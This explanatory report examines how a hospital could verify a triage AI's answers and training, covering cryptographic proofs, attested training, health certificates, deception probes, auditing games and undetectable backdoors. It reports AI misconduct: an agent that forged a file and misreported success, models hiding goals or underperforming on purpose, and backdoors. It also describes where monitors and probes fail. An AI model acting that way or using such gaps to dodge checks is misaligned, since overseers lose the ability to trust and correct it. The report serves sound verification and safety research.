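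Solberg and Song draw opposite conclusions from this. Solberg argues that a proof needs an exactly defined calculation, so the server should also use the whole-number version to answer users. That version performs better than the token comparison suggests. Whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song wants to leave the production server unchanged, because providers won't give up the fast floating-point arithmetic their services depend on.

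FlashProve-Next records intermediate results while the server runs normally. Afterwards it selects random pieces of the calculation and proves that each is correct to within a rounding tolerance. Because it checks each piece against the server's own recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from layer to layer. None of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculations across five models exceeded the tolerance.

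The price is a weaker guarantee. By default, Song sets the threshold at half, so a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. The system reliably catches anything above that. With 105 random checks in one group of calculations, a provider with half of them wrong escapes with probability $2^{-105}$, and even $2^{64}$ attempts would leave it a chance of only about

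$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

The proof in the table used a setting with about half as many checks. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the number of checks across three groups from 315 to 2,073, and the computation by a factor of 6.6.

This threshold makes sense for catching a vendor that saves money by serving a smaller model, since nearly every piece of the calculation would be wrong. It is a poor fit for the family's complaint. If the assistant writes 500 tokens of reasoning before the level and someone changes the final digit from 3 to 4, only 0.2% of the tokens are wrong, so the proof would probably pass. Song says the system doesn't try to prevent small changes like this.

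For triage, serving the whole-number version is the better choice. The approving body can test it like any other version of the model, and would see a loss of a point or two in accuracy before approving it. Exact arithmetic also rules out rounding as the cause of a mismatch, so if the proved answer is level 3 and the nurse saw level 4, either the record is wrong or another configuration gave her the answer.

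### What the hospital has to store

An answer can be checked later only if the hospital saves the right information when the assistant gives it. Proving the computation of a model that uses whole-number arithmetic requires less of this information than repeating the computation does, because the result doesn't depend on the hardware.

| Record for each answer | Re-execution | Proof of a whole-number model |
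|---|---|---|
| All text the model read, including hidden prompts and retrieved documents | Needed | Needed |
| The answer | Needed | Needed |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Needed | Needed |
| Hash of the weights and adapters, in the format used | Needed | Needed, as the published commitment |
| Software version | Needed, with a complete copy of the software | Needed for the rules of the whole-number model |
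| Processor model and how processors shared the work | Needed | Not needed |
| Batch size at every step | Needed, unless the software makes it irrelevant | Not needed |
| Hash of late activations, or a commitment to them | Needed to distinguish models that give the same level | Needed for the same reason, if the proof comes later |

For a note and answer totalling 1,000 tokens, the text takes about 4 KB, the batch sizes at most 2 KB, and the hashes and settings less than 1 KB. These records total about 350 MB a day for the triage assistant, compared with 65 TB for the full activations. The hospital also has to keep every version of the weights it has used, at 140 GB each. Each evening it should send an outsider one hash covering the day's records.

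The input text is the hardest part to keep, because privacy rules may require the hospital to delete it, and the model can't be rerun from a hash of the text. A hospital that must delete chats after 30 days should therefore store the complete input in the patient's record, including the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the nurse's note.

In the vendor variant, the hospital can ask for a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. It can store the proof and check it even after the vendor has retired the model. FlashProve's proofs would take about 940 GB a day, so the hospital might keep them only until the deadline for complaints. The contract can instead require the vendor to keep the weights and inputs and produce a proof on request. This is much cheaper, but the contract must also define what a missing proof means.

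Both re-execution and these proofs start from finished weights. They can show that a particular weights file produced the nurse's answer, but not how those weights were trained.

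## Proving how a model was trained

Even if the assessor can prove that the approved weights gave the nurse her answer, how those weights were trained may still matter. The approval would be worth little if the developer had trained the model on the approving body's 1,000 test notes.

Training is harder to prove than inference, partly because of its length. A large run can have 100,000 steps or more, and a rounding difference in one step carries over into all the later ones. The data are often secret because they are patients' records or the developer treats them as a trade secret. Training is also partly random, so two honestly conducted runs on the same data usually produce different models.

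The developer can also choose which run to show. Suppose it trains 100 equally good versions with different seeds, and chance makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 100 will score about 2.5 points too high on average. If the developer presents only that version, every step in its training record will still be genuine.

### Proof-of-learning

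Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the first formal scheme. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and a company that spreads training over other people's machines to be able to check the work. The scheme works as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with the settings, signatures of the data and a list of the examples used in each step.
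2. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, $W_t$, and repeats the next $k$ steps.
3. The verifier compares the result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the trainer's next checkpoint and accepts the segment if the distance between them is small enough:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) < \delta.$$

To save work, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a convincing history would take at least as much computation as training the model. They supported this with analysis and experiments, but did not prove it for every possible forgery.

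*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) then presented false records that passed the check and took much less work than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a verifier could stop those forgeries by changing its settings, but it also presented forgeries that took less work and succeeded across different settings. All seven people who proposed the scheme co-wrote the 2022 paper.

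Fang and colleagues traced part of the weakness to $\delta$, the verifier's tolerance for small differences. The verifier needs this tolerance because rounding differs between processors, but nobody understands this noise well enough to set a limit that accepts every honest run and no forged one. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would require better theory about how training behaves. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues still listed a version that resists forgery as an open problem.

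### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A record should identify the data a model was trained on, even if the trainer is willing to spend more on a forgery than on honest training. They offered a set of tests but did not claim to have proved them secure.

One defence ties the run to its data. The trainer hashes every example, hashes the results together with a short random number, and uses the output as the seed:

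$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\big).$$

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one example would produce a completely different order, so the trainer can't swap the dataset afterwards and keep the same history. But the trainer chooses $r$, so they can still run several versions and show the best.

Another test relies on a short-lived kind of memory. A model makes smaller errors on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. The verifier measures

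$$M = \text{average error on unseen examples} - \text{error on this example}.$$

In experiments on GPT-2, $M$ was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the example, and then declined. This pattern was missing if the trainer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data. When the verifier sampled 1% of the examples, the tests increased the computation needed for training by only 1.3%.

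But the verifier can't run the memory test on data it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one of 18 segments, and the test didn't detect it. Repeating that segment did reveal the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights indicated which segment to repeat. A smaller addition to a few segments could escape both checks. The method therefore can't yet rule out copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It also requires the trainer to show the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own training material.

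Later researchers repeat the training exactly, have hardware sign each stage as it happens, or prove the steps cryptographically. They have mostly stopped trying to judge whether a finished training history looks plausible.

### Exact replay

If a repeated training step matches the original to the last bit, the verifier needs no tolerance and can compare hashes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer calculates at a higher precision than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most small differences. Values close to a rounding boundary can still differ after rounding. If one GPU computes 0.4499 and another 0.4501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 and 0.5. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds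 them the same way.

The method reproduced both full training and fine-tuning of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and of a smaller image model. Badash and colleagues object that storing the rounding decisions takes a lot of space. Their emulator of GPU arithmetic doesn't need these records, but it covers only matrix multiplication.

An auditor with the same type of GPU can avoid both problems if the trainer fixes the order of every addition. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%, most on the longest inputs. Larger models are often trained with each layer split across several GPUs. The existing settings that make such training exactly repeatable reduce the transfer speed between those GPUs by 64% to 89%, though some of the delay can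 overlap with other work.

Saved hashes also make disagreements easy to locate. If the trainer and the auditor each have a hash for each of 10,000 steps, they can find the first mismatch by halving the range about 14 times, then examine only that step.

### Attested training

Exact replay still requires repeating the training. Attested hardware can instead sign a record while the training happens. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. Hospitals could use it to train a shared triage model without exchanging patients' notes.

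Each task runs in an isolated environment. One task might clean a hospital's data, another might train a model on them, and a third might merge the hospitals' updates. After each task, the system signs hashes of the inputs, the code and the output. An auditor links two records when one task's output is the other's input. If a hospital skips cleaning, the auditor will find no link from a cleaning task to its training task. If it changes its notes between rounds, the hash of the dataset changes.

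ExclaveFL slowed training by less than 12% in tests with four participants. Checking simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. The largest model tested had only 124 million parameters, so the overhead at 70 billion parameters is unknown.

Guo and colleagues designed the system to remain secure even if an attacker reads everything in the isolated environment, because the only secret is a signing key held in a separate security processor. This design would require changes to AMD's firmware, so they emulated the processor in software, which gives slightly weaker protection. A signed record shows only that a task ran at least once, so the rules would have to fix the seed in advance here too.

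The system's guarantees don't cover attacks that physically extract the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes a chip design to counter such attacks. A second processor beside each AI chip would monitor its data and instructions and sign statements about the training. Both would be inside an enclosure that erased the keys if anyone tampered with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses chips that could report the computing power, data and training techniques used, and lists tampering, privacy and cost among the unsolved problems. Nobody has built these chips for AI training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom hardware of this kind to take six to ten years.

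### Cryptographic proofs of training steps

A cryptographic proof of training doesn't require trust in the hardware, but it has to cover more computation than a proof of a model's answer. A training step includes a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image model.

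Fine-tuning with adapters takes less computation to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the published systems. The best one with a stated model size is VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the model takes another 156 to 554 seconds.

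If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one step of adapter training on a 70-billion-parameter model would take

$$249 \times \frac{70}{13} \approx 1{,}340 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 22 minutes. The time only doubled between 3 and 13 billion parameters, so this may be too high. On the other hand, it ignores memory. Xia and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter configuration did not fit on a 40 GB GPU, and a 70-billion-parameter model might need several large ones.

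Training the whole model from scratch is a different matter. Assume 15 trillion tokens of data, six operations per weight per token, and an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The training itself then takes

$$\frac{6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12})}{400 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds},$$

which is 4.4 million GPU-hours. At 1,000 times that, the proof would take 4.4 billion GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need five years, and at $2 an hour the bill would be nearly $9 billion. Even this is optimistic, because every weight changes at every step and the prover can't reuse its commitment to them.

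Checking such proofs is easy. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that combines the proofs of all the steps into a single 4.1 MB proof, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. Proving each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter. Xia and colleagues note that the model's size is not reported, so these times can't be scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters.

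Liang and colleagues have the developer prove a model's test scores rather than how it was trained, which avoids the computation that training proofs require. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's scores on them. For the operations the researchers measured, this took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text. The proof does not depend on how the developer trained the model. But because the weights are fixed before anyone sees the test, the developer can't train on it, which removes one of the main reasons for asking about the training data.

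### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that proofs could cover the training of the largest models if the auditor checked random parts of the run. Their plan has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. A device that the auditor controls also hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a run that never happened.
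3. The auditor picks steps and positions at random, after the hashes are final.
4. The developer repeats the chosen calculations and proves that the sampled numbers agree with the hashes.

This method checks the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic instead of an integer copy of it. If 1% of the numbers in a set were wrong, an auditor who sampled 4,605 of them would have only about a $0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$ chance of missing the errors. For a model with 405 billion parameters, proving one sampled step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The goal is for the whole scheme to add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and to have a working version in about 36 months.

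| Part of the scheme | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, 1.6% to 8.2% slower |
| Hashing during training | An early program added 1.6% to 3.3%; the target is 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Matching network traffic to the model's numbers | No agreed method |
| Proof of a language model's backward pass in floating-point arithmetic | Never demonstrated |
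| Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning | Left for later extensions |

Proving the backward pass is one of 13 open problems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list. They call it their riskiest milestone because failure would force them to redesign the scheme. The word "possible" in their title is therefore supported by estimates of the computation needed and a security argument, and their measurements cover only the preparations for a proof. Random checks would still take far less computation than proving every step, so the plan is a better starting point for large models than scaling up VeriLoRA.

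### These data, no other data, suitable data

People who ask for proof of training data may want to know that the developer used the declared data, that it used no other data, or that the data were lawful and suitable.

Current methods can establish that the developer used the declared data. The verifier knows which data to look for, and can replay the training steps, check the signed records or test the model's short-term memory of the training examples.

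Proving that the developer used nothing else is the hardest, because the verifier has to account for every change in the weights from the random starting point to the finished file. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, considers a developer that trains first on private data and then on the trust's. A record that began at the second stage would be accurate but omit the private data. The paper's proposed remedy is proof-of-learning, which has the weaknesses described above.

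Sampling catches only large additions. Suppose a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared. Under the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, $Q$ random checks of the inputs detect this with probability

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}.$$

If the developer doubled the data, seven checks would give the auditor a 99% chance of detecting it. If the developer added only 10%, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance. Adding the 1,000 test notes could be enough to spoil the approval test, but if the developer hid them among a billion other documents, $\alpha$ would be 1.000001 and the auditor would need about 4.6 million checks.

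Whether the data were lawful and suitable depends mostly on facts outside the computer. A proof can show that a filter ran on the data. In ExclaveFL's tests, removing abusive text took 257 seconds per participant and added 2% to the training time. But the filter can make mistakes, and a hash cannot show that patients consented to the use of their notes or that children's notes are a poor basis for rating adults. Someone has to examine the data and the permissions, and a proof can then tie that person's signed approval to the exact files used in training.

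### An update to the triage assistant

Fine-tuning is small enough for much stronger proof. Suppose the self-hosted assistant's approval includes a change control plan that lets the hospital retrain an adapter every three months, using notes whose triage levels senior nurses have corrected. This time there are 2,000 notes of about 1,000 tokens each. Training on two at a time takes 1,000 steps. The hospital could prove the update as follows:

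1. Before training, it sends the approving body a commitment to the base model, the notes, the code and the settings.
2. The approving body replies with a random number. The training software hashes this number together with the commitment to get the seed, so the hospital can't choose a convenient one.
3. The hospital trains the adapter with exactly repeatable software and saves a checkpoint after every step.
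4. The assessor repeats all 1,000 steps on the same type of GPU and compares the hash of the finished adapter.
5. The approving body chooses its test notes only after the hospital has committed to that adapter. If the adapter passes the plan's tests, its hash joins the list of approved configurations.

Repeating the whole run takes about 35 minutes of GPU time under the same assumptions as before, and would take only six hours at a tenth of that speed. The assessor therefore doesn't have to sample, and even one extra note would almost certainly be detected because it would change the final hash. For this update, the hospital can prove that the adapter was trained from the approved base model on the declared notes and nothing else.

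Storage is manageable too. An adapter with 200 million numbers takes about 2 GB per checkpoint, including the optimiser's extra numbers, so 1,000 checkpoints take 2 TB. The same number of checkpoints of the full model would take 700 TB. The hospital could still abandon a disappointing run and register another, but the approving body would see how many runs it had registered.

To replay the training, the assessor needs access to patients' notes, but the replay could take place inside the hospital. If privacy rules forbid even that, a cryptographic proof could replace it. At 1,340 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take about 370 GPU-hours and cost roughly $750, assuming a step with two notes takes no longer to prove than one of VeriLoRA's. Many GPUs could share the work, since the saved checkpoints let each prove a different step. The proof would only cover training in whole-number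 arithmetic, so the hospital would have to train the adapter that way. A vendor that wanted to keep its weights secret could use the same method.

None of this covers the training of the base model. If its developer published the weights without a verifiable training record, the hospital can't reconstruct one. The approving body should therefore certify the update as an adapter trained on these notes, starting from a base model with this hash. It can still ensure that the base model wasn't trained on the test notes by using notes that nurses wrote after the developer released the weights.

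## Certifying what happens inside the network

Hashes, attestation and replay can identify the configuration behind an answer. An approving body could also ask for proof that the network was working normally when it rated the patient with chest pain. It would set limits on measurements taken inside the network, and attested hardware would sign each reading. A signature shows only that the approved software obtained a particular reading, such as 0.7, so someone would still have to establish what that reading implies about the answer.

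### One author's health certificate

Ryan Fields, an independent author, proposed such a certificate in two drafts dated February 2026. In *The Model State Attestation Framework* (2026), or MSAF, Fields says existing evidence does not tie an answer to particular weights (identity), show that the network's internal measurements were normal at the time (health), or connect the model to its documented training (provenance). *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (2026) turns the framework into a detailed specification. Both drafts belong to what Fields calls the Auburn Patent Family and reserve parts of the method for a private version.

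The identity gap was already narrower than Fields suggests, since PAL\*M had signed the weights, query and answer together a month earlier. For identity and provenance, MAI-1 mostly combines existing tools, such as hardware attestation, hashes, a bill of materials and a transparency log. The health certificate is new. Each record must contain several measurements, the approved limit for each, and a status of green, yellow or red.

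| Measurement | What it tracks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How varied the outputs are | A minimum, set separately for each use |
| Gradient stability | In MSAF, spikes in the signals that adjust the weights; in MAI-1, how fast small differences in the weights grow | In MSAF, about 10 times the running average; in MAI-1, a maximum that depends on the model's design and training |
| Drift | In MSAF, change in the inputs since validation; in MAI-1, change in the outputs | A maximum |
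| Coherence | How smoothly the activations vary between connected items | In MSAF, 0.8 to 1.2 on a related scale; in MAI-1, a range measured on validation data |
| Chip temperature | Heat in the processor's fast memory | A ceiling, compulsory only for regulated, insured and federal uses |

A useful measurement must be available while the model is answering, have a justifiable limit, and help predict whether the answers are safe. None of the five clearly meets all three conditions.

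Gradients are the numbers that tell the optimiser how to change each weight. Software calculates them during training and normally doesn't during inference. MSAF's limit makes sense for training, where engineers already watch for sudden spikes, and the hospital could add it to the record of each adapter update. But MAI-1 requires a gradient stability reading in every record, including the record of a single answer. It defines this as the rate $\lambda$ at which a small difference $d$ between two sets of weights grows:

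$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The triage assistant's weights don't change between answers, so the distance between two slightly different copies stays the same. The rate at which they separate is therefore zero for every answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Entropy does exist at inference. If $p_i$ is the share of recent answers at level $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

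A floor on the entropy of the model's ratings would catch a model that broke down and rated every patient at level 3, because the entropy would be zero. But a program that ignored the notes and picked levels at random would score 2.32 bits, the highest possible value for five levels, and would pass any floor. On a day when 90% of patients belonged at level 3 and the rest were evenly spread across the other levels, a perfect model would score only 0.67 bits and might set off the alarm.

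Drift has a similar problem. MAI-1 compares the current distribution of outputs, $P_t$, with the distribution at validation, $P_0$:

$$D(P_t \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_i P_t(i) \ln \frac{P_t(i)}{P_0(i)}.$$

Suppose a faulty version moves 100 patients with chest pain from level 2 to level 4, and 100 patients with sprained ankles from level 4 to level 2. The totals are unchanged, so the drift is zero. But if the approved model receives milder cases in summer, and level 3 falls from 40% to 30% of answers while level 4 rises from 30% to 40%, the drift is 0.029. MSAF's version compares inputs, so it would detect a change in the patients but not in the model.

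Coherence is the hardest to interpret. Fields bases it on Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between the activations of connected items:

$$E = \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert f(v_i) - f(v_j) \rVert^2.$$

The definition doesn't specify which items to connect, and MSAF gives the range from 0.8 to 1.2 without a derivation. The energy can also change without affecting the model's answers. For example, an engineer could quadruple the energy of one set of activations by doubling them and halving the weights applied to them.

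Chip temperature is easy to understand, and overheating can corrupt a calculation, but a cool processor can still run a bad model. Fields also bases the temperature ceiling partly on a standard for DDR5 memory modules, which use a different kind of memory from the processor's cache.

An MAI-1 record includes both readings and limits, so anyone can check that an entropy of 2.1 is above a floor of 1.5. They can't check whether 1.5 was the right floor, because Fields keeps the method for setting it in the private version. Both drafts are specifications without an experiments section, so the claim that a model within all the limits is more likely to work correctly is a hypothesis.

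Fields concedes that the framework has many weaknesses. The drafts promise accountability and lower risk, but not safe, correct or unbiased answers. Two models with identical gradient readings can behave very differently. Rounding forces the numerical limits to be loose, which makes cheating possible. Anyone who knows what the certificate measures can also train a model to satisfy it. Fields cites an attack that planted a hidden behaviour by replacing a single attention head, a small part of one layer. The attack succeeded more than 99.55% of the time and evaded advanced detection methods.

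### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

Both drafts cite Rice's theorem (H. G. Rice, 1953) as the ultimate limit on what anyone can prove about a model. The theorem covers any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never prints the number 4". For any such property, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has it.

Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever or use unlimited memory. The triage assistant is one fixed network with finitely many weights, finitely many bits per number and a maximum note length. If the settings and seed are also fixed, it assigns one of five levels to each of a finite number of possible notes. A tester could in principle run every note, compare each result with an approved answer and eventually finish, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. It is more relevant to an agent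 that can write and run programs of any length.

The real obstacle is cost. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token notes is

$$128{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{5107}.$$

Some verification methods can avoid testing every input, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Somebody would also have to specify the correct level for every kind of patient, which is a medical problem.

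An impossible proof is not worth funding, but one that takes a lot of computation may be, because the computation needed might fall. Researchers have already proved useful facts about very small networks.

### Proofs from explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny one-layer networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are only $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million inputs, so a computer can test them all. The researchers instead wrote much shorter proofs based on an explanation of how the network finds the largest number. Shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, because the explanation left out small effects that added up.

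Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, worked with much larger models but certified something more modest. The method treats a network as a stack of blocks, one for each layer:

1. Software records what enters and leaves a block on a set of test prompts.
2. It builds a separate copy of the block in a simple, explicit format.
3. It runs the copy on the same inputs and measures the differences.
4. It writes the errors and the hashes of all the files into a certificate, which anyone with the files can recheck.

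Andric tested this on GPT-2 Small, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and three blocks of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The hospital's model is more than 20 times as large as the biggest of these. A complete rebuilt copy of TinyLlama predicted text almost exactly as well as the original on ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. The copy uses the original's weights, so the close match is not very surprising. As Andric acknowledges, the format makes the calculation explicit but doesn't explain what the weights mean.

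The certificates cover only the prompts that the software recorded. To say something about other inputs, Andric used the proof language Lean to prove a limit on the total error. If the copy of block $i$ is always within $\varepsilon_i$ of the original, and block $j$ can magnify a difference by at most $L_j$, then

$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x) \rVert \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

The theorem is correct, but its limit is far too loose to use. Andric's estimates of $L_j$ for five TinyLlama blocks ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. Even if $L_j$ were only 100,000 for each of the 21 blocks after the first, the limit would allow an initial error of 0.002 to grow to $2 \times 10^{102}$. The largest error Andric observed was about 2.1.

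BlockCert is more useful for documenting a change. Andric reduced part of TinyLlama's block 15 to a third of its normal strength. The model then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. A certificate can record exactly what changed and how the model performed before and after. If a hospital edited its model this way, an approving body could repeat the comparison, though it would still have to decide whether refusing 3 in 12 was good enough.

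### What a probe can detect

A probe requires much less understanding of the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation $a_k$ by a learned weight $w_k$, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k a_k)}}.$$

For one layer of a model the size of the hospital's, the probe needs about 8,192 weights, so running it costs almost nothing.

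Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They gave a model true statements, with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and cut each statement off before its last five words. They trained the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens to distinguish the honest instructions from the deceptive ones. The probe's score for a new answer is its average over the whole reply.

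Seth and Sankarapu cite the results as evidence that internal measurements can support an audit. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, meaning it scored a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one at least 96% of the time. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Those detection rates depend on where the researchers set the alarm threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens from all the calibration answers, instead of one average score per answer as the method described. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

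A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for a busy hospital. If nearly all of the triage assistant's 50,000 daily answers are honest, the probe will raise about

$$50{,}000 \times 0.01 = 500$$

false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 hours of staff time. If ten answers a day were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about seven of them, so only 1.4% of alarms would be real.

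A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when the false-alarm rate has to be low. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) studied agents that carry out everyday tasks and sometimes misreport what they did. One agent couldn't forward a return label, so it wrote its own file under the same name, sent that and reported success. The researchers ran records of such tasks through an open model and trained probes on its activations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probes also measured how the open model processed the record, not what happened inside the agent that wrote it.

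A probe's accuracy also depends on the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate activation patterns that encoded deception, depending on the model, so a probe that relies on one pattern could miss others. The approving body would therefore have to retest the probe whenever the hospital changed its model or adapter.

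A more basic problem for triage is that a deception probe is meant to detect statements that conflict with what the network represents as true. If the network wrongly represents the patient's chest pain as minor, assigning level 4 is a mistake rather than deception, and even a perfect deception probe should not flag it. A probe for uncertainty might be more useful, but it would need its own tests on triage notes.

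### When training hides the problem

Most early tests used models that were instructed to lie. A regulator would worry more about a model that acquired a hidden goal in training. Cooney and colleagues created 13 such models for testing. They trained one group, for example, to assume that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. These models' written reasoning showed the assumption even when they denied it in their answers.

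On ordinary prompted lies, the 2025 probe design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. On the specially trained models, the median fell to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. A new probe that read the activations after the question "did you lie?" reached 0.65. Cooney and colleagues concluded that such detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one tool among several. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that earlier detectors also often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie, especially those that the transcript alone didn't reveal.

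Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on seven of the same kinds of trained model and an eighth of their own. They used 163,016 transcripts to train more complex probes, which combined information from six layers and many tokens. On five of the eight models, their main probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 when distinguishing false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. Its AUROC was lower on the two gender models (0.81 and 0.83) and on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics (0.63).

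These probes also did well at catching agents that secretly carried out a second task. Their best AUROC on one set of tests was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest software that read only the agents' actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a large language model acting as a monitor. However, the researchers set each threshold on the test data. A hospital would have to set its threshold beforehand, so its false-alarm rate could be higher.

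The eighth model shows why a certificate would have to include the system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it identified the user as a free customer, even though the weights and the denial were the same. The researchers suggest that in its free-customer role, the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal.

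| Probe and test | False-alarm rate | Deceptive answers caught | False alarms per 50,000 honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, role-playing, original threshold | 1% (intended) | 96% | 500 |
| The same, corrected threshold | 1% | 73.2% | 500 |
| Agents misreporting their work | 1% | 18.9% | 500 |
| The same | 2% | 56.8% | 1,000 |
| Bird Labs model, business customer | 2% | 94% | 1,000 |
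| Bird Labs model, free customer | 2% | 2% | 1,000 |

Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, so that a probe stops detecting a behaviour that is still present.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a secret objective and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited flaws in the software used to score its answers in training. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, but a fourth team that could only query the model did not.

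This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from reading the network's internals. The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. All the teams had been told to look for something wrong, and the model did have a secret objective. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in an ordinary triage model can't tell whether the model has no problem or the audit missed one.

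Later results are mixed. The AuditBench benchmark contains models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained to resist confessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that internal tools gave an automated auditor no advantage on this benchmark. Their own probes did better, but a much simpler check exposed hidden goals about as well. This check compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, and had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their main probe.

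### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Some hidden behaviours may be impossible to find by inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

A dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, which the trainer can create with a secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find such an input by querying the model. But someone who examines the network's structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

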